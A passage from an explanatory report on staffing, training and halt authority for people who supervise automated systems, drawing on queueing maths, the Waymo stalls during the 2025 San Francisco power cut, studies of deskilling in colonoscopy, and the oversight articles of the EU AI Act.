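With 26 alerts an hour and two supervisors, about half the alerts have to wait, and the average wait is 2.2 minutes. A third supervisor cuts the average to about 18 seconds. The difference matters most for urgent cases, such as the earlier example of the filling tank, where the supervisor had six minutes to start investigating. About 13% of alerts would wait longer than that with two supervisors, and fewer than 1% with three.

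Waits grow slowly at first and then very fast as utilisation approaches 100%. For two supervisors who take three minutes per alert:

| Alerts an hour | Utilisation | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 1 minute |
| 26 | 65% | 2.2 minutes |
| 32 | 80% | 5 minutes |
| 36 | 90% | 13 minutes |
| 38 | 95% | 28 minutes |

Larger teams can be busier without leaving alerts waiting long, because someone is more likely to be free. A desk with ten times as many alerts as the running example would need only 15 supervisors, rather than 20, to keep the average wait under a minute, and they would be busy 87% of the time. But a 15% rise in alerts would overwhelm them, whereas the team of two could absorb a rise of about 50%.

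People also make more mistakes when they are busy, which the formula ignores. A common rule is to keep utilisation below about 70%. Missy Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain (2007) tested 42 US Navy personnel in a simulation where each person redirected 8, 12 or 16 missiles in flight while doing other tasks. Performance and situation awareness were significantly worse with 16 missiles, and the researchers proposed that such a decline should be expected when people are busy more than 70% of the time. They noted a similar drop among air traffic controllers who handled 17 aircraft instead of 10 or 11.

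The experiment supports leaving some slack, but it can't establish an exact threshold for other jobs because it compared only three loads, and redirecting missiles is quite unlike judging a flagged decision. The 70% limit also applies to all of a person's work, including tasks other than alerts. The two supervisors in the running example spend 65% of their time on alerts, so they would reach the limit after three minutes an hour of writing notes or answering colleagues.

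### One person and several machines

Roboticists use a different formula when one person looks after several machines. Neglect time is how long a machine can run acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person needs to deal with it when it stops. The number of machines that one person can handle is the fan-out:

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{neglect time} + \text{interaction time}}{\text{interaction time}}$$

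A delivery robot that runs for 57 minutes and then needs three minutes of help has a fan-out of 20.

This is an upper limit that works only if each robot stops just as the person finishes with the previous one. If the robots stop at random, with the same averages, the person is busy 87% of the time and a stopped robot waits more than nine minutes for attention. With 15 robots, the person is busy about 70% of the time and the wait falls to four and a half minutes.

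Switching between machines also takes time, because the person has to work out what each one was doing. Cummings and Paul Mitchell (2008) added several kinds of waiting to a simulation of one operator with multiple drones. The number of drones the operator could handle fell by up to 67%, mainly because of delays from lost situation awareness.

In the worst case, a fault stops all 20 robots together, the last one waits 57 minutes, and the average wait is nearly half an hour. Erlang's formula doesn't account for such a fault either, because it assumes that alerts arrive independently at a steady average rate. It also assumes that handling times vary in a particular way and that whoever is free takes the alert that has waited longest. Some of these assumptions are harmless. If every alert took exactly three minutes, for instance, waits would be roughly half as long. The independence assumption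 matters far more, because one cause can trigger hundreds of alerts, as in the alarm flood at Milford Haven.

Suppose alerts in the running example triple to 78 an hour. Two supervisors can handle 40, so they fall behind by 38 alerts an hour. If the surge lasts an hour and alerts then return to normal, the supervisors need almost three more hours to clear the backlog.

### The power cut in San Francisco

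On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. The robotaxi company Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote assistance agent a request to confirm that it is safe to cross, and they wait for a reply.

The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). In a later filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported no notable problems in the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above usual and agents took longer to answer. Some cars sat at dark junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 pm.

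Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area. After more than 96% of these, the car drove on by itself. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic, so the total overstates the effect of slow answers. Staff or emergency workers had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

Firefighters, police and dispatchers reach Waymo through a separate hotline, but the surge delayed answers there too. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) records that city dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 pm and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building while a dispatcher waited on hold. According to Mass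 Transit's *CA* (2026), the mayor ended up texting Waymo's co-chief executive the locations of stuck cars.

The requests were linked in two ways. The power cut caused many of them, and waiting cars then caused more trouble by blocking the road. Bryant Walker Smith noted in a commentary for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society that some robotaxis were blocking others. Agents may therefore have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if they treat each request separately. Answering requests in order of arrival, as Erlang's formula assumes, could leave the car at the front of a jam until last.

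The city identified 42 incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Staff were too busy to record everything, so the true number is probably higher. Most reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service. Suspending service stopped new trips but couldn't by itself move the cars already stuck.

### What Waymo changed

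Most of the specific changes Waymo announced detect or reduce surges in requests rather than add staff. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert, so the company can react sooner. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, so the cars have more context and send fewer requests. Waymo introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its fleet was small and said it was adjusting them to the fleet's current size.

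Fewer checks shorten the queue, but a car may then misjudge a junction that an agent would have judged correctly. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argued to the San Francisco Chronicle that the jams would have cleared if the cars could have proceeded without the extra check. Whether fewer checks are worth the risk depends on how often agents refuse a request to cross, a figure Waymo did not give in its blog post or filing.

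Waymo also described a round-the-clock team of incident managers, more than 100 specialists on call, a triage system for operational problems and more training for hotline staff. It told a hearing in March 2026 that it had strengthened its "surge-staffing" but gave no numbers, according to Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026), an Italian news report. SFCTA says the company's representatives also declined to say when Waymo would have more capacity to respond.

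Later disruptions had other causes. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymos got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Some ran out of power and needed towing. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that the cars blocked traffic for hours. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the mayor took the matter up with the state. In November, several Waymos stalled when streets flooded, according to Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026).

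Neither event tests the fix for dark traffic lights, but they suggest that preparing for the last surge gives limited protection against the next one. More remote agents also wouldn't have moved a car with a dead battery, which needs a tow truck, and there is a separate wait for those. Routine help also remained slow. *Waymos Are a Huge Drain on Public Resources, Government Data Shows* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that calls from the city's traffic centre to Waymo about stalled cars have averaged about 20 minutes since 2024, with no sign of improvement.

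### Seventy agents for 3,000 cars

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one agent for every 43 vehicles. The agents answer requests rather than watch the cars continuously, so their workload depends on how many requests arrive and how long each takes.

The ratio of cars to agents doesn't show how often cars request help or how busy the agents are. Waymo had 70 agents and 3,000 cars, which drove more than four million miles a week, or about 24,000 an hour. If each request took one minute and agents were busy half the time, they would answer 2,100 requests an hour, or one for every 11 miles driven. If they were busy 5% of the time, there would be one request for every 113 miles. Tripling the requests would overwhelm the agents in the first case, but in the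 second they would still be busy only 15% of the time.

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often their vehicles needed remote help. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report his office published the following month, says that all seven refused to answer. Motional, one of the seven, did say that unusual stationary obstacles had fallen from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%. Those figures are shares, so the total number of interactions could have risen or fallen.

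Markey also asked how long a vehicle waits for a person to start helping after it sends a request. The report instead gives network delays, the time a signal takes to travel. Average delays ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, and Waymo's were 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 for those abroad. A slow network can give an agent an outdated picture of the road, but on the evening of the power cut the problem was the wait for a free agent, which could happen even with an excellent network.

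Of the seven companies, only Waymo used agents overseas. About half of its agents worked in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. Senator Markey asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate the industry's remote assistance and said he was preparing legislation.

### Rules on response times

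The report from Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance, but California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026, which it summarises in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. When local emergency officials close off an area, companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert.

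A response-time rule indirectly determines how many supervisors are needed. San Francisco's dispatchers made 31 calls in about five hours during the power cut. Suppose each call would have taken five minutes if answered at once. By Erlang's formula, one dedicated person would miss the 30-second target on about half the calls, two people on 9%, and three on about 1%. Those three would each be busy only 17% of the time. Guaranteeing a fast answer means paying people to wait, so they need other work they can drop immediately.

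The rule covers calls from first responders. The department's announcement doesn't mention a deadline for answering requests from the cars themselves or a minimum number of staff, so a company could meet the 30-second target while its cars waited at junctions for ten minutes. The two-minute rule sets a deadline for sending the instruction, but a car stuck in a jam can't carry it out. Speed targets also don't prevent wrong answers. Markey's report cites a case in which an agent gave a Waymo incorrect information and the car illegally passed a stopped school bus.

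California also requires more data on vehicles that become immobilised, and the department can now limit a company's fleet size when safety requires it. It could use this power to keep a fleet no larger than its staff can support. SFMTA had asked for emergency-planning duties that grow with the fleet. Cummings and Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told Reuters they wanted extra permit requirements once a fleet passes a certain size. Cummings also wanted companies to have backup remote operations for a catastrophic failure.

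### Shifts, breaks and nights

The calculations so far count only the supervisors on duty at one time, and an owner has to employ many more. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one supervisor on duty around the clock takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each. Allowing for holidays and illness, keeping two on duty takes about ten employees.

Companies arrange those hours differently. Remote assistance staff at Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, work 12-hour day or night shifts, alternating between three and four days a week, according to Interiano (2026), in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*. They must leave their desks during breaks and can report fatigue without penalty. May Mobility's letter, published with Interiano's, describes an eight-and-a-quarter-hour workday, including a half-hour lunch and a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Managers there assess each agent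 before the shift and remove anyone who becomes too tired. Neither letter includes data on whether these policies reduce errors.

The best evidence on working hours comes from industrial accidents. Simon Folkard and Philip Tucker (2003) reviewed studies of shift work and found that the risk of accidents and injuries was about 30% higher on night shifts than on morning shifts, and that it rose over successive nights. The risk was also roughly a quarter higher on twelve-hour shifts than on eight-hour ones. But twelve-hour shifts mean two handovers a day instead of three, and a supervisor can lose track of an open case at any handover.

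Tucker, Folkard and Macdonald (2003) studied injuries at a car plant and found that the risk in the last half-hour before a break was about twice that in the first half-hour after one. People watching a screen may need breaks even more often. In Norman Mackworth's wartime experiments, people who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest avoided the usual decline in detection. Rotating supervisors between watching and other duties might have a similar effect, though doing another task isn't the same as resting. Injuries on an assembly line are also an imperfect guide to missed alerts. The studies agree on the direction of each effect, which supports regular breaks and short runs of night shifts but doesn't justify a particular timetable.

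Supervisors also need cover during breaks. If one of the two supervisors in the running example takes a half-hour lunch, 13 alerts arrive in that time and the other can handle only ten. If the alerts are urgent, a third person has to step in. One way to cover nights is to employ people in a time zone where it is daytime. Waymo's agents in the Philippines could provide this cover, although Markey objects that they aren't required to have a US driving licence.

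A surge reserve helps only if it arrives quickly. When alerts triple in the running example, two supervisors are 19 alerts behind after half an hour. If two more people join them then, the four can handle 80 alerts an hour, barely more than the 78 arriving, so the backlog stays at about 19 until the surge ends. The four then clear it in about 20 minutes. A reserve that takes an hour to arrive would start with a backlog of 38. The reserve must also be available during the surge. A power cut or earthquake may keep people from reaching work, and in a large company, several cities can need the same specialists at once because of the same event.

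### When nobody can be added

If there aren't enough supervisors, the owner can reduce the work reaching them. Better filters do this over months, but during a surge it's quickest to slow the system down. With alerts at three times the usual rate, two supervisors could stay below 70% utilisation if the system ran at about a third of its normal speed. This assumes that alerts fall in proportion to the number of decisions the system makes. Slowing the system wouldn't help with a failed data feed that raises an alert every minute at any speed.

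Narrowing the system's scope is less disruptive if the trouble has an identifiable source. If a feed fails, for example, the system can stop making the decisions that depend on it and continue with the rest. Keeping robotaxis out of an area before a crowd gathers is also easier than removing them afterwards. San Francisco now uses virtual boundaries to keep them out of large events, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation.

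Pausing the whole system is the last resort, and it works best before the queue is long. Waymo had hours of warning before it paused. Some traffic lights had gone dark by noon, and at about 3 pm Waymo began sending cars back to its depot because its own buildings were losing power. At 4 pm it told the San Francisco Chronicle that it was still serving the city. Requests surged at about 5 pm, and Waymo paused service shortly before 6 pm. It then told cars to pull over and brought them back in waves, because sending hundreds back at once would have added to the traffic.

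Owners can avoid some of that delay by deciding in advance what will trigger a slowdown or pause. The rate of new alerts is a better trigger than the number waiting alone, because it gives an earlier warning. By the time many alerts are waiting, the backlog may take hours to clear. In the running example, two supervisors can handle ten alerts in 15 minutes, and about 6.5 normally arrive. By chance alone, 15 or more would arrive in only about one 15-minute period in 330, or roughly once every ten shifts. An owner could slow the system when that happens and pause it if the rate stays high for another 15 minutes. For Waymo, the number of dark traffic lights would have given an even earlier warning, since the cars were crossing them for hours before the requests piled up.

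## What skills does a supervisor need, and how are they kept?

The staffing calculations assumed that the supervisor on duty can judge any alert correctly in about three minutes. That depends on what the supervisor knows, and automation tends to take away the work people used to learn it from.

### Four skills

Suppose the system in the running example checks drug orders, and it approves an adult dose for a small child. A supervisor has to know the work, in this case pharmacy, to see the danger. Knowing how this particular system fails also helps. A supervisor who knows that the software uses 70 kilograms when a weight is missing will correct the order and also check for other children with no recorded weight.

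Diagnosis is the skill of finding the shared cause of several alerts. When a corrupted data feed triggers 150 of the day's 209 alerts, a supervisor may judge all 150 flagged decisions correctly without asking why there are so many.

A supervisor also has to decide to intervene before the evidence is complete. This is hard even for people who understand the situation, because stopping the system causes a certain and immediate loss, while the harm it is meant to prevent might never have happened. At Milford Haven, the operators tried to keep a unit running when they should have shut it down.

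### Experts in the work or specialists in failures

An owner can teach the system's weaknesses to people who already know the work, or hire specialists in detecting system failures. Gaube and colleagues include both in their framework for human oversight. In their hospital example, a senior radiologist corrects the AI system's errors on individual scans, while a clinical safety officer watches for drift, a gradual change in how well the system performs. The radiologist can spot a missed haemorrhage that the safety officer would not recognise, but the safety officer may notice from the totals that the system has started to miss more haemorrhages.

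Experts in the work are the better choice for answering alerts, since most alerts require a judgment about whether one decision is right. A specialist who didn't know pharmacy would have to pass most drug alerts to someone else, and each would wait in a second queue. But experts have spent their careers learning the mistakes people make, and software makes different ones. The experienced graders described earlier also began by redoing the AI system's work, which left them no time to look for patterns in its errors.

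A small team could put experts on the desk and keep a specialist on call, but the specialist should also review the desk's results routinely. If the experts call only when they suspect a system failure, the team depends on them to recognize such failures, which is the skill they are least likely to have.

Future experts may also be harder to train, because people become good at checking drug orders through practice, and the system now does the checking.

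### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper mainly about process plants. Designers automate a job because they consider people slow and unreliable. They then leave people the tasks they couldn't automate, including taking over when the automation fails.

Skills fade without use. People quickly recall knowledge they use often, and they find out whether their ideas about a plant are right by acting on them and seeing what happens. An operator who only watches gets neither kind of practice. Automation also tends to fail in unusual conditions, so an out-of-practice operator has to handle cases that would be difficult even for a skilled one.

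Bainbridge warned that the first generation of supervisors can hide the problem of lost manual skills, because they learned the job by hand before it was automated and their successors won't have. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely intervene.

In the running example, about ten employees share the work, with two on duty at a time. If a serious surge in alerts happens once a year, each employee has a one in five chance of being on duty for it, and so faces one every five years on average. If engineers halve the number of surges, each employee faces one every ten years.

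Research on pilots partly supports the argument. Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann (2016) had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and found their hand-flying mostly intact. The pilots had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising instrument failures. The trouble with mental tasks matters more for someone at a dashboard, whose work is almost entirely mental. Neither study followed pilots from before they used automation, so other differences between pilots could explain some of the results.

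Laboratory experiments have found similar results, but the cause may be different. Linda Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments and found that more automation improved routine performance but made people worse at coping when the automation failed. Most such experiments are too short for skills to fade much. The participants had probably lost track of what the system was doing, and a better display might help with that more than practice would.

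### Colonoscopy before and after AI

Doctors use colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel, partly to find adenomas, which are growths that can become cancerous. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the doctor's screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied whether doctors' ability to detect adenomas without AI changed after four Polish centres introduced such software in late 2021.

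The centres then switched the AI software on or off according to the date, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after, excluding each centre's first 100 procedures under the new arrangement. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

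Before AI was introduced, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. After it was introduced, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it. The difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

Other changes could have caused the fall in detection. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, and the new patients may have differed in ways the adjustment did not account for. The reason for the examination was unknown in more than a third of cases. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that the heavier workload could have lowered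 detection. Detection rates also fell most at the centres where they were highest initially, as would happen if those initial rates had been high partly by luck.

The results with AI are also hard to interpret. In the later period, doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before they had ever used it, although that difference could be due to chance. Their skills may have declined and the software only partly made up for it, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas.

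Even if AI did cause the fall, three months is a short time for doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that reliance on AI made the doctors less motivated and less focused when the AI was off. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors moved their eyes less when the software helped them. A lapse in attention might recover faster than a lost skill, but patients examined in the meantime would be no better off.

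### Replies and later studies

In a letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors may reasonably practise a task less once a tool does it reliably, and focus on something else, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. This becomes unsafe when the hospital doesn't preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is missing or wrong. They recommended measuring performance separately with and without AI, and scheduling periods of work or simulation with it switched off. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had designed their study to generate hypotheses, and called for trials to establish whether the effect is real.

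Two other studies found no decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed a Japanese centre for three years. Half its examination rooms had AI detection software, and the analysis covered 4,712 matched patients. In the rooms without the software, doctors who had been good at finding adenomas continued to improve, and the others showed no significant change. The matching was imperfect, however. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the researchers acknowledged that patients examined without AI had 31 invasive cancers, compared with 16 among those examined with it, and attributed this mainly to differences they hadn't measured.

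In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) studied 13 Norwegian doctors who performed 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while using it, and after it was removed. The study counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, so its percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

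| Share of patients with a finding | Poland | Norway, experienced doctors | Norway, inexperienced doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| With AI | 25.3% | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| Without AI, afterwards | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors improved while they had the software. Their detection rate was higher afterwards mostly because of which doctors did the work, as three of the seven performed only 14 to 25 colonoscopies in the last phase. Once the analysis adjusted for differences between doctors, the group's detection rate was about the same as at the start.

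Among the experienced doctors, the small decline could easily be due to chance. But the confidence interval is also consistent with a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The software didn't help these doctors, so they may never have relied on it. The study also left out the smallest polyps, where these systems help most and where a loss of unaided skill might show first.

Together, the three studies make deskilling in colonoscopy plausible but don't establish it. The doctors in these studies were still performing the procedure themselves. A supervisor who stops doing the work altogether loses much more practice, so Bainbridge's argument applies more strongly to that job.

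Some fading skills are not worth maintaining. In *Reply to Lei et al*, Mori, Kopylov and colleagues (2026) compare AI to calculators, which save time even if they erode people's arithmetic. But they want to protect life-critical skills such as resuscitation, and they mention simulation as one way to do it. Supervisors need to keep the skills for recognising a failure and for continuing urgent work while the system is off.

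### Training that includes failures

Supervisors who have only seen a system work well may check it too little. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey (2008) tested whether training could prevent this. Twenty-four people ran a simulated process plant with software that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. Some saw the software give wrong diagnoses during training, while the others were only told that it could be wrong.

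Participants who had seen the software fail during training later checked more of the relevant readings before accepting a diagnosis, but still not all the ones they needed to. When the software eventually gave a wrong diagnosis, a minority of participants followed it, and they tended to be the ones who checked least. The experiment shows that the training improved checking, but too few people followed the wrong diagnosis to show that the training prevented this error.

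More checking doesn't always lead to a better decision. In later experiments, Manzey, Juliane Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) found that people sometimes followed wrong advice even after looking at information that contradicted it. Some explained the contradiction away, and others seemed not to take in what they were looking at. Training should therefore test both whether supervisors open the records and whether they reach the right decision.

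Warnings about automation bias have had mixed results when used alone. After Linda Skitka and colleagues (2000) taught students about the bias, the students were less likely to follow wrong advice but still overlooked problems that the automation hadn't reported. Kathleen Mosier and colleagues (2001) tried similar training with professional aircrews, and also displayed prompts to verify the automation's information. Neither the training nor the prompts had a detectable effect. A yearly reminder that the system can make mistakes probably won't help much, especially with faults that raise no alert.

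### Reactor operators and remote drivers

Nuclear power has some of the most demanding requirements for supervisors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long required anyone who operates a commercial reactor's controls to hold a licence. Candidates must pass a written examination and an operating test, which includes handling faults on a simulator. The licence lasts six years.

Operators then retrain in a continuous programme, with an operating test every year and a comprehensive written examination every two years. To keep their licence active, they must also work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to the controls. The rule requires recent practice, which Bainbridge's argument and the long-haul pilots' results suggest operators need to stay competent.

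Simulators can prepare people only for the faults programmed into them. The commission that investigated Three Mile Island found that the simulator used to train the plant's operators could not reproduce the conditions of the accident. Training on a fixed list of emergencies may even lead people to mistake an unfamiliar fault for a familiar one.

The public requirements for robotaxi staff are far lighter. According to Senator Edward J. Markey's office, Waymo requires its overseas agents to hold a local driving licence but not an American one. The other companies' staff hold US licences, apart from a few at Motional who can't get one because of a physical disability. Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour, while staff at the other companies generally only give the car guidance.

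A driving test checks whether an agent knows the work, but not whether they know how the car's software fails, can tell that fifty requests have one cause, or can act quickly in a surge. The dispute over American licences therefore concerns only part of what the job requires. When Markey's office asked about the Waymo that passed a stopped school bus, it wanted to know whether the agent had a US licence. It also asked whether the agent was looking at an outdated picture, a problem that a licence wouldn't solve.

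All seven companies told the senator that their cars would ignore dangerous advice from staff. If the cars did this reliably, it would justify lighter training for staff than for reactor operators, since a reactor has no comparable protection against every mistake its operators make. The school bus case is evidence that the cars don't always ignore dangerous advice.

### AI literacy in European law

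Article 4 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, required organisations that develop or use AI systems to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, meaning the knowledge to use AI in an informed way and understand its risks. It set no syllabus, examination or minimum hours. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing this requirement with a duty on itself and the member states to encourage such training. Amendments to the Act took effect in July 2026, so employers should check the current wording of Article 4 before relying on the 2024 text.

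General literacy is a low standard for someone who may have to stop a system. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues explain in *Challenges of Human Oversight* that the Act separately requires organisations to assign oversight of high-risk systems to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

### A training plan for the running example

The ten supervisors could start with this schedule. The hours are a matter of judgement, because none of the research above shows how much practice is enough.

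| Training | Time for each supervisor | Main skill |
|---|---|---|
| Manual work | Two hours a week | Judging the work |
| Failure cases | One hour a week | Knowing how the system fails |
| Surge drill | Two hours a quarter | Diagnosis |
| Practice in halting | Part of every surge drill | Deciding to intervene |

This takes the team about 32 hours a week in total, so the owner would need roughly one more employee. Each supervisor can expect one real surge every five years, and four drills a year would give them twenty practice surges in that time.

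In the manual sessions, supervisors decide cases before they see what the system decided. They can do 40 cases a week at three minutes each. If the cases were a random sample, only one in a thousand would be faulty, and a supervisor would see a faulty case about twice a year. Trainers should therefore add past faulty cases to the sessions and promptly tell supervisors which ones they missed.

Adding faults to the closed cases used for practice may also make supervisors less likely to miss rare faults at work. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that short practice periods with many targets and full feedback kept people reporting targets more readily when targets became rare again, but didn't help people see them better. Supervisors who trained this way might therefore also refuse more sound decisions, so the team should track both missed faults and refused sound decisions. These practice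 faults differ from seeded faults, which are known errors placed in live work to test supervision.

The weekly failure session uses the system's own mistakes. Some should be wrong decisions with persuasive explanations, and others should be faults that raised no alert, because the students who learned about automation bias still missed these. The session should also include sound decisions that look wrong, or supervisors will learn to reject everything unusual. Whenever engineers change the system, they should replace the cases that no longer represent how it fails.

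For a surge drill, a trainer replays alerts at three times the normal rate. Two supervisors can open only about half of them, so they can't keep up by working through them in order. They have to look for a common cause, call in the reserve and decide whether to slow the system. Some drills should contain two unrelated faults, because supervisors who always find a single cause will stop looking once they have one. At least one drill a year should use a failure that nobody on the team has seen.

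At some point in every drill, the supervisors must also either halt the system or record why they are letting it run. Halting should sometimes be the wrong choice, so that they practise making the decision instead of halting out of habit. After a halt, they have to continue the urgent work by hand. The system makes about 1,250 decisions an hour and two supervisors can make 40, so they also need to practise choosing which cases can't wait.

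## What formal authority does a supervisor need to halt a system?

Halt authority is the formal power to stop or suspend an automated system without first asking permission. Supervisors need it during ordinary work as well as in drills. A supervisor can have a stop button and still lack this authority, for example if the owner's rules allow only a manager to press it.

### The parts of halt authority

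Suppose a supervisor in the running example suspects at 3 am that the system that checks drug orders has started using the wrong patient weights. The supervisor can act with confidence only if a written mandate has already settled several things.

A supervisor's formal authority needs to specify what they may stop: a single order, all orders for children, or the whole system. The power to stop single decisions isn't enough in a large failure. If one decision in ten became faulty, the system would make 125 faulty decisions an hour, but two supervisors can handle only 40 cases in that time.

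The mandate also has to state the grounds for a halt. If it requires a confirmed malfunction, the system keeps running while the supervisor looks for proof. Reasonable suspicion allows earlier action but leads to more mistaken stops. Requiring a manager's approval can delay a halt, especially at night, when someone may have to wake the manager first. The mandate should also name who decides when the supervisor is ill or on a break.

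Anyone who can restart the system can cancel the stop, and a manager under pressure to meet an output target might do so within a minute, before anyone has found the cause of the problem. The mandate should also protect a person who stops the system mistakenly but in good faith, because few people will use a power that could get them fired.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The main oversight duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants, assess creditworthiness or decide who gets public benefits. The Act divides these duties between providers, who develop a system or sell it under their name, and deployers, who use it.

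The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the law as amended in July 2026, requires the provider to supply the system in a form that lets its overseers disregard, override or reverse its output, or choose not to use the system at all (Article 14(4)(d)). They must also be able to intervene, or to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state (Article 14(4)(e)). Both requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate". The provider can build the oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

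The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, many teams point to an organisational chart as evidence that they have done this and assume that is enough. A chart shows who reports to whom, but not whether the supervisor is allowed to halt the system.

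Article 26(5) also requires a deployer to suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay if it has reason to consider that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. "Reason to consider" is well short of proof, and an owner could copy this threshold into a halt mandate. But the duty falls on the organisation, so it doesn't by itself give an employee the power to suspend a system.

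Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 defines "authority" or settles whether a supervisor may act without permission, who decides when the supervisor is absent, who may restart the system, or what happens to someone who stops it by mistake. A deployer could require supervisors to phone a manager first and argue that this complies because Article 26(3) preserves its freedom to organise its own resources. A supervisor could reply that someone who must wait for permission is not "enabled" to interrupt the system. The supervisor's reading fits the purpose of Article 14 better, but that article governs how providers design and supply systems, and a court would have to decide how far it limits a deployer's internal rules.

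When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face, Article 14(5) bars the deployer from acting on the match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately confirmed it. This requirement does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. It also does not require two people to agree before stopping the system.

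### When the duties apply

These duties are not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It also softened the AI literacy duty to a duty to support staff's learning.

| System | Articles 14 and 26 apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment or public benefits | 2 December 2027 |
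| AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

An older system is one that was on the market or in use before the duties began. Private companies can keep using such a system without complying unless its design changes significantly, so some supervisors may wait many years for these protections. The regulation also moved machinery to a part of the Act where Articles 14 and 26 do not apply directly. Cars were already in that part, so neither article applies directly to robotaxis.

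Official guidance is also incomplete. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) covers which systems count as high-risk, and leaves the requirements and the duties of providers and deployers to later guidelines. None of these guidelines will be binding. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft means that owners can't take a system out of the high-risk category by putting a person in the process.

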